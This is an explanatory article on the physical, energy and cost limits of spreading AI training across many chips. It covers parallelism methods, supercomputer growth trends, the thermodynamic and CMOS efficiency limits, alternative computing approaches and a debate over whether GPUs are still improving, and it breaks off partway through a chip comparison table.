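# Hardware limits on scaling AI training across many chips: physics, energy, cost and forecasts

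## How is one training run spread over many chips?

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets them. A program feeds the model examples, measures the error in its output, shifts every weight a little to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Almost all of the work is multiplication and addition. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single multiplication or addition. The total for one model is its training compute. FLOP/s is the number of operations a processor performs each second.

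Epoch AI (2026), a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020. Processors have improved much more slowly, so developers have made up most of the difference by connecting more of them. The largest sites now hold hundreds of thousands. How long this can continue depends a good deal on how a training run uses so many processors.

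### From die to campus

AI training runs on accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors designed for the matrix arithmetic that AI uses. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. The smallest unit is the die, a single rectangle of silicon. Manufacturers mount one or more dies in a package, next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and connect them with very short, dense wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell generation has two dies per package. A company that announces 100,000 chips is normally counting packages.

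Several packages sit on a board, and boards slide into a rack, a cabinet roughly as tall as a person. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes one current design, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which holds 72 GPUs. Each of its 18 compute trays holds four GPUs and two ordinary processors. Another nine trays hold a total of 18 switch chips. Every GPU has 18 ports, one for each switch chip, so it can reach any other GPU through a single switch. Each GPU can exchange up to 1.8 terabytes a second (TB/s), or about 130 TB/s for the whole rack.

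Network cards, optical fibre and several tiers of switches connect racks into a cluster. More fibre connects the buildings of a campus.

These links differ greatly in speed, so engineers distinguish between the scale-up domain and the scale-out network. A scale-up domain is a group of accelerators joined by the fastest links, so that they work almost as one machine. The scale-out network connects many such domains. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (Devraj, Bowen and Singh, 2026) reports an order-of-magnitude gap in bandwidth between the two. Travel time also varies on the scale-out network, because a message crosses several switches and shares its links with other traffic, whereas every pair of GPUs inside a domain has the same direct path.

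The boundary between the two depends on the system. The cluster in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) uses Nvidia's B300 chips in servers of eight, and the domain ends at the server. In the NVL72, it covers the whole rack. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026) says domains now range from tens to thousands of accelerators across vendors, and its examples include Google's TPU pods. In the eight-GPU servers, each GPU's fast links carry about 900 gigabytes (GB) a second in each direction, nine times as much as its network link, which carries 100 GB (800 gigabits) a second each way.

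### One training step

Training proceeds in steps, each using a batch of examples. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text cut into tokens (words or parts of words). In the forward pass, the batch runs through the model layer by layer, and the program compares the model's predictions with the real text. In the backward pass, the program works from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. The weight update then applies these changes.

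Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, a standard rule in the field that *ScAn-Bench* (2026) uses. The forward pass takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes twice as many because it computes gradients for each layer's inputs as well as its weights.

Two dependencies limit how far developers can divide this work, however many chips they add. A layer cannot start until the layer before it has finished, and a training step cannot start until the previous weight update is complete.

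### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each chip, or group of chips, holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the examples in a batch. To keep the copies identical, they combine their gradients once per step, before the weight update, in an all-reduce, an exchange that gives every participant the sum of all the gradients. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the size of this exchange as two bytes per parameter in the usual 16-bit format. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is 140 GB. Sending it once takes 1.4 seconds over an 800-gigabit link and about 0.16 seconds over the fast links inside a domain. Much of the exchange can happen during the backward pass, since the gradients of the last layers are ready first. A common variant saves memory by storing only a slice of the weights on each chip. The chips then assemble each layer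 shortly before they use it, which adds traffic at every layer.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across chips. A layer consists mostly of multiplications by large matrices, and each chip takes a piece of every matrix. Each chip therefore produces only a partial result, and the chips have to combine these before the calculation can continue. According to Devraj and colleagues, this takes an all-reduce in each sublayer. A model with 80 layers of two sublayers each needs 160 all-reduces in the forward pass and about as many in the backward pass. The chips usually have nothing else to compute during an all-reduce, so developers tend to keep tensor parallelism inside the scale-up domain.

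Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layer. The first group of chips, or stage, holds the first layers, the next stage holds the following ones, and so on. Traffic is light by comparison because, as *ChipLight* (2026) describes it, each stage sends data only to its neighbour. Layer outputs travel forward and the corresponding gradients travel back. However, some chips sit idle, because the last stage has no work until the first examples reach it, and the first stage runs out of work while the last examples are still passing through later stages. Developers cut the batch into small pieces to keep more stages busy, but some idle time, known as the bubble, remains.

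Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers consist of many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Different chips hold different experts, so at each of these layers every token must be sent to the chips that hold its experts, and the results must then be collected. This communication pattern is called all-to-all. The traffic can be uneven because some experts receive more tokens than others.

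Large runs combine these methods, and the total number of chips is the product of the number of ways each method divides the work. *WLB-LLM* (2025) illustrates a job with two-way tensor parallelism, four pipeline stages, four-way data parallelism and two-way context parallelism, a newer method that divides long texts between chips. The job uses 2 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 64 chips. To go from 64 chips to 100,000, developers mostly increase data parallelism, because its exchange happens only once per step and tolerates the slower network best. This requires either a larger batch or fewer examples for each copy of the model.

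Neither all-reduce nor all-to-all can finish until every chip in the group has supplied its data, so one late chip holds up the whole group.

### The compute identity

However developers divide the work, the total obeys a simple identity:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × duration

Take 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, roughly that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022 in 16-bit arithmetic. Together they could perform 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation they deliver 4 × 10¹⁹, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds, so the run comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the rule of six, this would train a model of one trillion parameters on some 58 trillion tokens. (For a mixture-of-experts model only the parameters that each token actually uses count.)

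Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak FLOP/s that goes into useful model arithmetic. A chip reaches its peak only if its arithmetic units are never idle. In practice, they sit idle while data arrives from memory or other chips, while a pipeline fills, or after a fault. These losses tend to grow as a run spreads over more chips. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) assume an average utilisation of 40% in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

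The choice matters when outsiders estimate a run from its hardware. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of language models, applies the identity to check the models against the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act. Utilisation values based on measurements of a smaller model give an estimate of 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the largest one, while assuming a flat 30% would give less than half that. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations from parameters and data where it can, as Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains. Even the estimates Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three in either direction, and the speculative ones by a factor of about thirty.

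### Why growth leans on the number of chips

Some factors in the identity have more room to grow than others. Utilisation has the least, since from 40% it could rise by a factor of 2.5 at most. Longer training runs have contributed considerably to compute growth. The duration of the ten largest runs grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year between 2019 and 2025, but at that pace the largest runs of 2030 would last 16 months, which Pilz and colleagues consider longer than optimal. Epoch AI warns that compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers train on more chips.

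Pilz and colleagues compiled data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating. Performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 2.7). The number of chips per system and the performance per chip contributed about equally, each growing by a factor of 1.6 a year (1.5 to 1.8 and 1.5 to 1.7, respectively).

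The growth rate looks less certain than the even split between more chips and faster chips. In January 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 27,648 chips. In March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000. Peak performance rose by a factor of about 57 between them, or only 1.9 times a year. This comparison understates the general trend because Summit was exceptionally large for its time, but it shows how much the estimated rate depends on the starting point. The dataset also covers just 10–20% of existing capacity. The split between Summit and Colossus is still about even, since Colossus had about seven times as many chips and each was about eight times as fast.

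Growth in training compute relies more on chip count than an even split might suggest. Part of the gain per chip came from filling the largest machines with the newest chips. AI chips in general improved by only 1.28 times a year in 32-bit arithmetic and 1.38 times in 16-bit. Developers have also been aiming for total growth of more than 2.5 times a year. If training compute is to keep growing fivefold a year while duration stays fixed and chips improve by 1.6 times, the number of chips in a run must roughly triple every year. If chips improve by only 1.38 times, it must grow 3.6 times.

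Pilz and colleagues also extended their trends to June 2030. If power needs kept doubling every 13 months and hardware costs kept growing 1.9 times a year, the leading system would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts (GW) of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors supply. They thought companies could obtain the chips and the money. They forecast that two million chips would be between 1% and 27% of a year's world production, and technology companies had already announced investments on a similar scale to the $200 billion. They were more worried about power, which they expected to push companies towards training across several sites.

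The extrapolation has so far been too low. The table compares it with Epoch AI's August 2026 estimate for Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus in Memphis (*Colossus 2*, 2026).

| | Colossus, March 2025 | Trend for June 2026 | Colossus 2, August 2026 | Trend for June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity in H100-equivalents | 200,000 | 500,000 | 1.1 million | 20 million |
| Chips | 200,000 | 300,000 | about 500,000 | 2 million |
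| Power | 300 MW | 600 MW | 946 MW | 9 GW |
| Cost | $7 billion | $14 billion | $35.8 billion | $200 billion |

An H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one H100. The newer chips in Colossus 2 are each worth a little over two, which explains its chip count. The costs are not quite comparable, because the trend figures leave out buildings and the estimate for Colossus 2 probably includes them. The power figures differ in the opposite direction, because 946 MW covers the computing equipment but not its cooling. In capacity, the site was about a year ahead of the trend, which reaches one million H100-equivalents in June 2027.

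### The scale reached in 2026

Colossus 2 is no longer the largest site by power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked the New Carlisle campus, which Amazon operates for Anthropic, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW for computing equipment. Such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Epoch AI still called Colossus 2 the largest in the world by computing capacity that month.

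As of September 2026, the largest single training run that Epoch AI knew of was for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at approximately 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Larger runs have quite possibly taken place since Grok 4, but developers often publish too little for a direct estimate. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a speculative figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a leading model of 2026.

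Sites now have more computing capacity than the known training runs needed. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about 13 days. However, three companies share the site, and much of the world's AI capacity goes into experiments and serving users, so the whole site may not be used for one model. Pilz and colleagues found a similar margin throughout 2019–2025, when the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required.

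Several limits could stop the number of chips in a training run from rising further. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information and a minimum time for a signal to cross a building or a continent. Engineering problems arise before those limits are reached, chiefly how to move data between chips fast enough to keep them busy and how to finish a run in a reasonable time when its steps must happen in sequence. Electricity, memory chips and other parts can be in short supply for years until suppliers catch up. Developers may run out of money before reaching any of these limits if their models don't bring in enough revenue to pay for the next site.

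## How much energy must a computation use?

The minimum energy for erasing information follows from Landauer's principle, which Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived in 1961. A bit has two possible states, 0 and 1, and erasing it means putting it into one fixed state regardless of what it held before. The computer then has fewer possible states than it had. By the second law of thermodynamics total disorder cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much disorder as the computer lost, and they gain it as heat. The minimum per bit is

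E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At 300 K, or 27 °C, kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules (J) and the Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J.

Processors erase bits all the time. An AND gate takes two input bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. If it returns 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and the gate doesn't store which.

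### Why real switches need more

A transistor working at the Landauer limit would be useless, because thermal noise, the random motion of its atoms, would keep flipping it. The chance that this noise carries a bit over an energy barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT), which is one half when E equals kT ln 2. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip has about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switching events a second. It would make about 60 errors a second with barriers of 40 kT, but probably none in the age of the universe with barriers of 100 kT.

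*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical minimum energy for reliable digital logic at about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules (aJ, 10⁻¹⁸ J), per switching event. Its simulations of a state-of-the-art transistor give 30–50 aJ, about a hundred times this minimum and more than ten thousand times the Landauer limit.

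### From one switch to one operation

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu of Epoch AI made the most detailed attempt to turn such figures into a limit for whole processors. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), they estimated how many operations per joule CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in nearly all processors, could ever deliver. They chose four-bit operations because less precise arithmetic takes less energy, and four bits is about the lowest precision at which anyone has proposed to train neural networks.

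The transistor part of the calculation multiplies the energy per switch by the number of switches per FLOP. Ho and colleagues start from Landauer's principle (they print 4 × 10⁻²¹ J, which is kT without the factor ln 2) and add one or two orders of magnitude for reliability, settling on 0.03–1 aJ per switch. They base the number of switches on a four-bit multiplier, whose 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders need 368 transistors, which a good designer might reduce to 300. Only about a tenth of the transistors on a chip typically switch in a given cycle, so their minimum is about 30 switches per FLOP. Their maximum is 3,000, to account for control circuits and other overhead. Together these ranges give between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule.

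Wires also use energy, because each switching transistor has to charge the wire that carries its output. The energy needed is the wire's capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) × voltage squared. Capacitance is proportional to length, so the wire energy per FLOP is capacitance per metre × length × number of wires × voltage squared. Ho and colleagues assume one wire per switch.

| Quantity | Best case | Worst case | Present chips |
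|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 0.03 aJ | 1 aJ | 30–50 aJ |
| Switches, and wires, per four-bit FLOP | 30 | 3,000 | n/a |
| Wire capacitance, farads per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | about 240 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | about 0.7 V |

To combine the two energy requirements, Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from each range, giving every order of magnitude equal weight, and added up the energy. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit FLOP per joule, or about 0.2 femtojoules (fJ, 10⁻¹⁵ J) per operation, with one standard deviation being a factor of five in either direction.

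### Why wires matter more than transistors

Smaller transistors have less capacitance and so take less energy to switch. Wires benefit much less from shrinking, because their capacitance per metre has stayed at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads since at least 2007. The industry's 2022 roadmap projected no reduction for another 15 years. Thinner wires also have more resistance, which slows the signal down. Better insulation between wires could reduce capacitance by a factor of four at most, but the materials tend to be too brittle for chip manufacturing. The total length of wire on a chip has grown to kilometres.

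However, the published ranges overstate the difference between wires and transistors. Ho and colleagues report 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule for wires, but multiplying their inputs gives 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. With the corrected range, wires and transistors use about the same energy at the midpoint, and wires dominate only towards the high-energy end, where they use 14 times as much. The best case for wires is also unattainable, since it implies less than kT ln 2 per wire. The error hardly affects the combined estimate. Adding the two energies, assuming uncorrelated inputs, gives roughly 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule.

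A stronger reason to worry about wires is that the model covers only the short ones inside the arithmetic unit. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 fJ, sending a single bit across the chip takes 600 fJ, and reading one bit from memory takes about 5,000 fJ. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 500 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Chips save energy by reusing each number many times after fetching it, but they can't avoid moving data altogether. The whole H100 uses about 700 fJ per 16-bit operation at full speed, nearly five times the energy of the arithmetic. So 4.7 × 10¹⁵ is best read as a ceiling for the arithmetic, and a complete chip would probably not reach it.

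### Leakage and the end of Dennard scaling

Transistors also leak a little current when they are off. At 10 nanoamperes each, a typical figure for older flat transistors, 80 billion of them would waste 520 watts (W), most of the H100's 700 W. Designers solved this in the 2010s with the FinFET, in which the gate surrounds a raised fin of silicon on three sides and shuts off the current far more effectively. With the figures Ho and colleagues use, leakage falls to about 0.01 W, and they leave it out of their model. This is reasonable at present voltages but doubtful at 0.1 V, because lower voltages make leakage harder to control. Studies they cite find that circuits use the least energy at around 0.2 V, since below that the extra leakage outweighs the energy saved by lowering the voltage.

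The same problem ended Dennard scaling, which had allowed chips to improve for decades without running hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described this scaling in 1974. If engineers make every dimension of a transistor 1.4 times smaller and lower the voltage by the same factor, capacitance also falls by that factor, so the energy per switch (capacitance × voltage squared) falls by a factor of about 2.7. The transistor can switch 1.4 times as often, so it uses about half the power. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so power per unit of area stays the same.

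This worked until the mid-2000s. A lower supply voltage requires a lower threshold voltage, the point at which a transistor turns on, and at room temperature leakage rises about tenfold for every 60-millivolt reduction in the threshold. Engineers could not keep lowering the threshold, so supply voltages have barely changed since. At a fixed voltage, the same shrink reduces the energy per switch by a factor of only 1.4. Twice as many transistors in the same area then produce 1.4 times the heat at an unchanged clock speed, or twice the heat if the clock speeds up as before.

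Designers responded by holding clock speeds at a few gigahertz, adding more parallel units, and leaving parts of the chip idle. Even so, the H100 package draws 700 W for an 814 mm² die, or 86 W per square centimetre. Since then, more computing has mostly required more silicon and more power, which is a large part of why developers now add chips.

### How much room is left

Ho and colleagues compared their limit with the H100, which performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit FLOP per joule. They assumed that the energy a multiplication uses grows with the square of its precision, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a four-bit one. On that assumption, the limit is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit FLOP per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency.

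Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports a rate at which a 207-fold improvement would take 16 years, from 2023 to 2039. Ho and colleagues cite a slower rate for GPUs in 32-bit arithmetic, one doubling every 2.7 years, at which it would take about 21 years, until 2044. The factor-of-five uncertainty in the estimate shifts these dates by about five or six years either way.

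The calculation is different for a 2026 chip with circuits for four-bit arithmetic. Nvidia rates its Rubin GPU at 35 × 10¹⁵ four-bit FLOP/s for training. Its higher figure for inference, 50 × 10¹⁵, relies on skipping values close to zero. The power of a single chip is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* cites an unofficial figure of 2.3 kilowatts (kW), up from the 1.8 kW that Nvidia originally announced. For a full rack of 72 GPUs, Nvidia's documentation lists a maximum of 227 kW, including the ordinary processors and switches.

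| | Precision | FLOP per joule | Room below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 207-fold |
| Rubin, chip only | 16-bit | 1.7–2.2 × 10¹² | 130- to 170-fold |
| Rubin, chip only | four-bit | 1.5–1.9 × 10¹³ | 240- to 310-fold |
| Rubin, full rack | four-bit | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 420-fold |

In four-bit arithmetic, more room for improvement remains in 2026 than was originally estimated in 2023. The difference comes from how the 207-fold figure was calculated, not from a fall in efficiency. That figure is based on the implicit assumption that the H100 is 16 times as efficient at four bits as at 16 bits, but Rubin, which was built for four-bit work, is only about nine times as efficient at four bits as at 16. The four-bit comparison is better because it needs no assumption about how energy depends on precision. It leaves 16 to 18 years of improvement at 40% a year, or 21 to 24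 years at the slower rate.

Chips' energy efficiency may not keep improving by 40% a year. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, which is four years older. Much of the recent gain came from lower precision, and there is little or no room to go below four bits, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. If progress slows for this reason, chips will reach the CMOS limit later, but in the meantime they will do less computing per joule than if the 40% rate had held.

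### How earlier forecasts fared

People have both overestimated and underestimated future gains in energy efficiency. Between 1946 and 2000, operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years, a trend known as Koomey's law. If that trend had continued from 2000 to 2022, efficiency would have risen about 26,000-fold. Instead, it doubled every 2.7 years, for a gain closer to 280-fold.

Warnings about hard limits on energy efficiency have tended to be too pessimistic. In the early 2000s the semiconductor industry's roadmap predicted that leakage would account for most of a processor's power by the end of the decade, but a 2014 study found that it accounted for less than 2%. In 2005 the computer scientist Michael Frank put the maximum for the technology of the day at about 10 billion 64-bit FLOP per joule. Rubin reaches 14 to 18 billion, even though Nvidia designed it for much less precise arithmetic.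 Such limits can go out of date quickly, though Rubin's figure doesn't refute Frank's, which applied to 2005 technology and came with no range of uncertainty.

A more recent example is *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which puts the CMOS floor at about 100 fJ per operation. It cites Ho and colleagues, who estimate about 0.2 fJ for a four-bit operation and 3.4 fJ for a 16-bit one. Rubin already needs only 50 to 65 fJ at four bits, which is below the paper's floor, so a floor means little unless the precision is stated.

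Mamaluy and colleagues report that the US Department of Energy's roadmap calls for a 100-fold improvement in the efficiency of microelectronics within ten years and a 1,000-fold improvement within twenty. For AI chips, the ten-year target would require efficiency to improve by 58% a year, well above the recent trend. The twenty-year target would require only 41% a year, but it exceeds the 240- to 420-fold improvement that remains under the central CMOS estimate. Chips could probably meet it only if one of the assumptions behind that estimate no longer applied.

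### Reversible computing

Ho and colleagues assume that each time a transistor or wire switches, the chip loses nearly all the energy it put into it. Reversible computing tries to recover that energy. It uses logic that erases no information, so the computation can run backwards, and a power supply that raises and lowers the voltage gradually (adiabatic switching).

A conventional circuit that charges a capacitance C to a voltage V loses ½CV² however good its transistors are. Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, give the loss for a supply that rises steadily over a time t through a resistance R:

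E = (2RC/t) × ½CV²

If t is 20 times RC, the circuit loses a tenth as much energy as a conventional one. Doubling t halves the loss, and in principle t can be doubled indefinitely.

In practice, some energy is lost no matter how slowly the voltage changes. In the circuits of Łukowski and colleagues, the transistor that returns charge to the supply turns off once the voltage falls below its threshold, and the remaining charge drains away, losing its energy as heat. *RENESIS* (2026) points out that an adiabatic gate also loses the full CV² when it erases a bit, and CV² is at present more than ten thousand times Landauer's minimum of kT ln 2. Avoiding erasure takes extra circuitry and several precisely timed power supplies.

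Łukowski and colleagues simulated such circuits in a 16-nanometre process and found energy savings of up to about fivefold. The largest savings came at reduced clock speeds and raised voltages, and conventional circuits waste the most energy when the voltage is high. A companion study, *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic* (Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026), reports energy reductions by factors of up to 3.83 for single gates and 5.3 for an adder, relative to an estimate for conventional logic.

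Measured savings are smaller. The London start-up Vaire Computing, where Frank now works, tested a chip called Ice River in August 2025. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that it drew about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Vaire had earlier given a figure of 50%. The two figures may measure different things, since Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. A factor of 1.41 corresponds to a saving of 29%. Vaire told eeNews Europe for *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy* that Ice River contains only basic logic, which the company deliberately left unoptimised.

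Cost may be a bigger obstacle than physics. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of Vaire, argues in an interview with FirstPrinciples that AI can make up for slow chips by using more of them. At half the clock speed, an ideal adiabatic chip needs half the energy per operation and a quarter of the power, so two of them can do the work of one full-speed chip with half the electricity. But according to Ho and colleagues, an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. At those prices, a buyer would spend $30,000 on a second chip to save $1,500. Buying it makes sense only if chips become much cheaper, or if a developer has plenty of money and cannot get more electricity.

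### Analogue and optical computing

Digital multiplication takes thousands of switching events, but an analogue circuit can multiply with a handful of charge transfers. If the circuit stores a weight as an electrical conductance and applies an input as a voltage, the resulting current is their product, and currents that flow into the same wire add automatically. The weights can stay in the circuit, which also avoids much of the memory traffic. This approach, called in-memory computing, falls outside the limit of Ho and colleagues because they assume digital logic and separate memory.

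In exchange, analogue circuits give up precision. Noise and small differences between devices affect every result, and converting signals to and from digital form takes energy. A trained model can often tolerate the imprecision, but training is harder because it depends on many small corrections to the weights. IBM researchers showed in 2023 that an analogue chip could run a speech-recognition model with its weights stored in phase-change memory. Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that one analogue design, with two transistors and a capacitor per multiplication, could use 1–100 fJ per operation. That estimate covers only the device, not signal conversion or the rest of the system. Rubin already falls within this range at four bits, so an analogue accelerator would have to get close to the lower end to justify the loss of precision.

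Optical computing replaces some electrical signals with light. Light does not have to charge a wire, so the energy needed to send a signal depends much less on distance. Suitable optical components can also perform multiplications as light passes through them. But the data starts and ends in electronic memory, and every conversion between light and electricity uses energy. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter reported that its photonic processor could run image-recognition and language models with nearly the accuracy of electronic chips. Light has a clearer advantage in carrying data between chips, where distances are longer and the arithmetic can stay electronic.

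## Are AI chips still improving?

Physics would allow chips a few hundred times as efficient as those of 2026, but designers may never get that far. Tim Dettmers, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and works at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks designers have already made nearly all the progress they will make. He is known for methods that run large models in four-bit arithmetic. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argued largely from the state of hardware that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do everything people can, is not coming.

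Dan Fu answered a week later with an essay called "Yes, AGI Can Happen". Fu teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and leads the kernel team at Together AI, a cloud company. Kernels are the low-level programs that run on GPUs.

### Dettmers's argument

Dettmers argues that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but the numbers still have to travel to the arithmetic units, and they travel further on average when the memory is larger. His example is the cache, the small memory on the chip. Processors have several levels of cache, all built with the same technology, and the larger levels are slower because they are further from the arithmetic units. *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), a set of slides by the Stanford computer architect John Hennessy, lists energy figures consistent with this argument. Reading the first, second and third levels of cache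 takes 10, 20 and 100 picojoules, and reading memory outside the chip takes far more. Dettmers says designers could easily put 10¹⁹ FLOP/s on one chip, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

He then claims that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018. Since then, in his account, manufacturers have added features that each give a one-time gain: 16-bit precision, tensor cores (circuits that multiply small matrices in a single instruction), high-bandwidth memory, a unit that copies blocks of data without occupying the rest of the processor, and finally 8-bit and then 4-bit precision. He expects any further change to trade memory against speed. Better racks and data centres can still help, but he thinks those gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.

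Finally, Dettmers argues that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. While GPUs improved exponentially, AI developers could make steady progress with roughly steady increases in spending. Without better GPUs, spending itself has to grow exponentially, and he concludes that there are "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

Dettmers is right that moving data accounts for most of the energy use. That energy grows in proportion to the length of the wire. The square of the distance, which Dettmers gives, applies to the delay in a plain wire, and designers place amplifiers along long wires so that the delay also grows in proportion to length. Hennessy's breakdown of Google's second-generation TPU gives 44% of the area to memory and 39% to arithmetic, so Dettmers also overstates when he says that memory takes up almost all of a chip's area. That TPU dates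 from 2017, and memory's share may well have grown since, because memory cells have shrunk more slowly than other circuits.

### Fu's reply

Fu accepts that physical constraints exist but thinks AI is far from reaching them. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), a summary of his essay, leading training runs such as those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often use only about 20% of the hardware's peak performance, and utilisation often falls to single-digit percentages when models serve users. He expects better software and training in four-bit arithmetic to recover much of the unused capacity. He also calls existing models a lagging indicator because they were trained on older hardware. At the time, no model had yet come from a cluster of more than 100,000 latest-generation chips.

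The 20% and the 40% that Pilz and colleagues assume can describe the same run, depending on whether its speed is compared with the chip's 8-bit or 16-bit peak. Meta reported 390 × 10¹² FLOP/s per GPU for Llama 4 Behemoth, a figure that Vladimir Nesov quotes on the forum LessWrong. An H100 has a peak of 1,979 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and half that in 16-bit. Meta trained in 8-bit, so it used 20% of the peak, but the same speed would be 39% of the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and its main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.66 million GPU-hours. By the rule of six, that is about 340 × 10¹² FLOP/s per GPU, or 17% of the 8-bit peak and 35% of the 16-bit peak. Developers who switched to 8-bit arithmetic had therefore gained little of the doubling in speed that it offers in theory.

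Fu therefore has a good case that software could recover some of the unused capacity, but the gain is limited. Raising utilization from 20% to 40% would double the useful output of every chip. At fivefold growth a year, a doubling equals about five months of growth.

His figure for serving users partly supports Dettmers. To generate one token for one user, a chip must read every active parameter from memory but performs only two operations with each. In 16-bit format that is one FLOP per byte, whereas an H100 can perform about 295 FLOP in the time it takes to read a byte. Serving one user at a time, it would run at 0.3% of its peak. When a chip serves many users at once, it can read the parameters once for all of them, but it must also read separate data for each user's conversation. Slow memory therefore accounts for much of the unused capacity, and better kernels can only partly change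 that.

The argument that models lag behind chips is stronger. Dettmers called the gains from scaling in 2025 unimpressive and took Google's Gemini as a possible sign of a plateau. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 79% of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, up from none in mid-2024. Chips bought that late could have contributed little to the models he was judging. Developers also keep training on older chips for years. For leading designs since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI finds that the last frontier model trained on a chip was published a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release.

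### Eight years of chips compared

To test the claim about 2018, the table compares chips at the same precision, starting with the V100, Nvidia's leading AI chip that year. Speeds are the makers' peak figures for 16-bit arithmetic, in TFLOP/s (10¹² FLOP/s), excluding the higher ratings that rely on skipping zeros. The B200 and B300 are the versions in Nvidia's rack systems. Their die areas, and Rubin's, assume two dies of about 800 mm² each. Prices are in 2025 dollars. The V100's price corresponds to a launch price of about $10,000, and the others are calculated from Epoch AI's estimates of performance per dollar.

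| | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin | TPU v6e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2024 |
| 16-bit TFLOP/s | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 4,000 | 918 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 8 | 8 | 22 | 1.6 |
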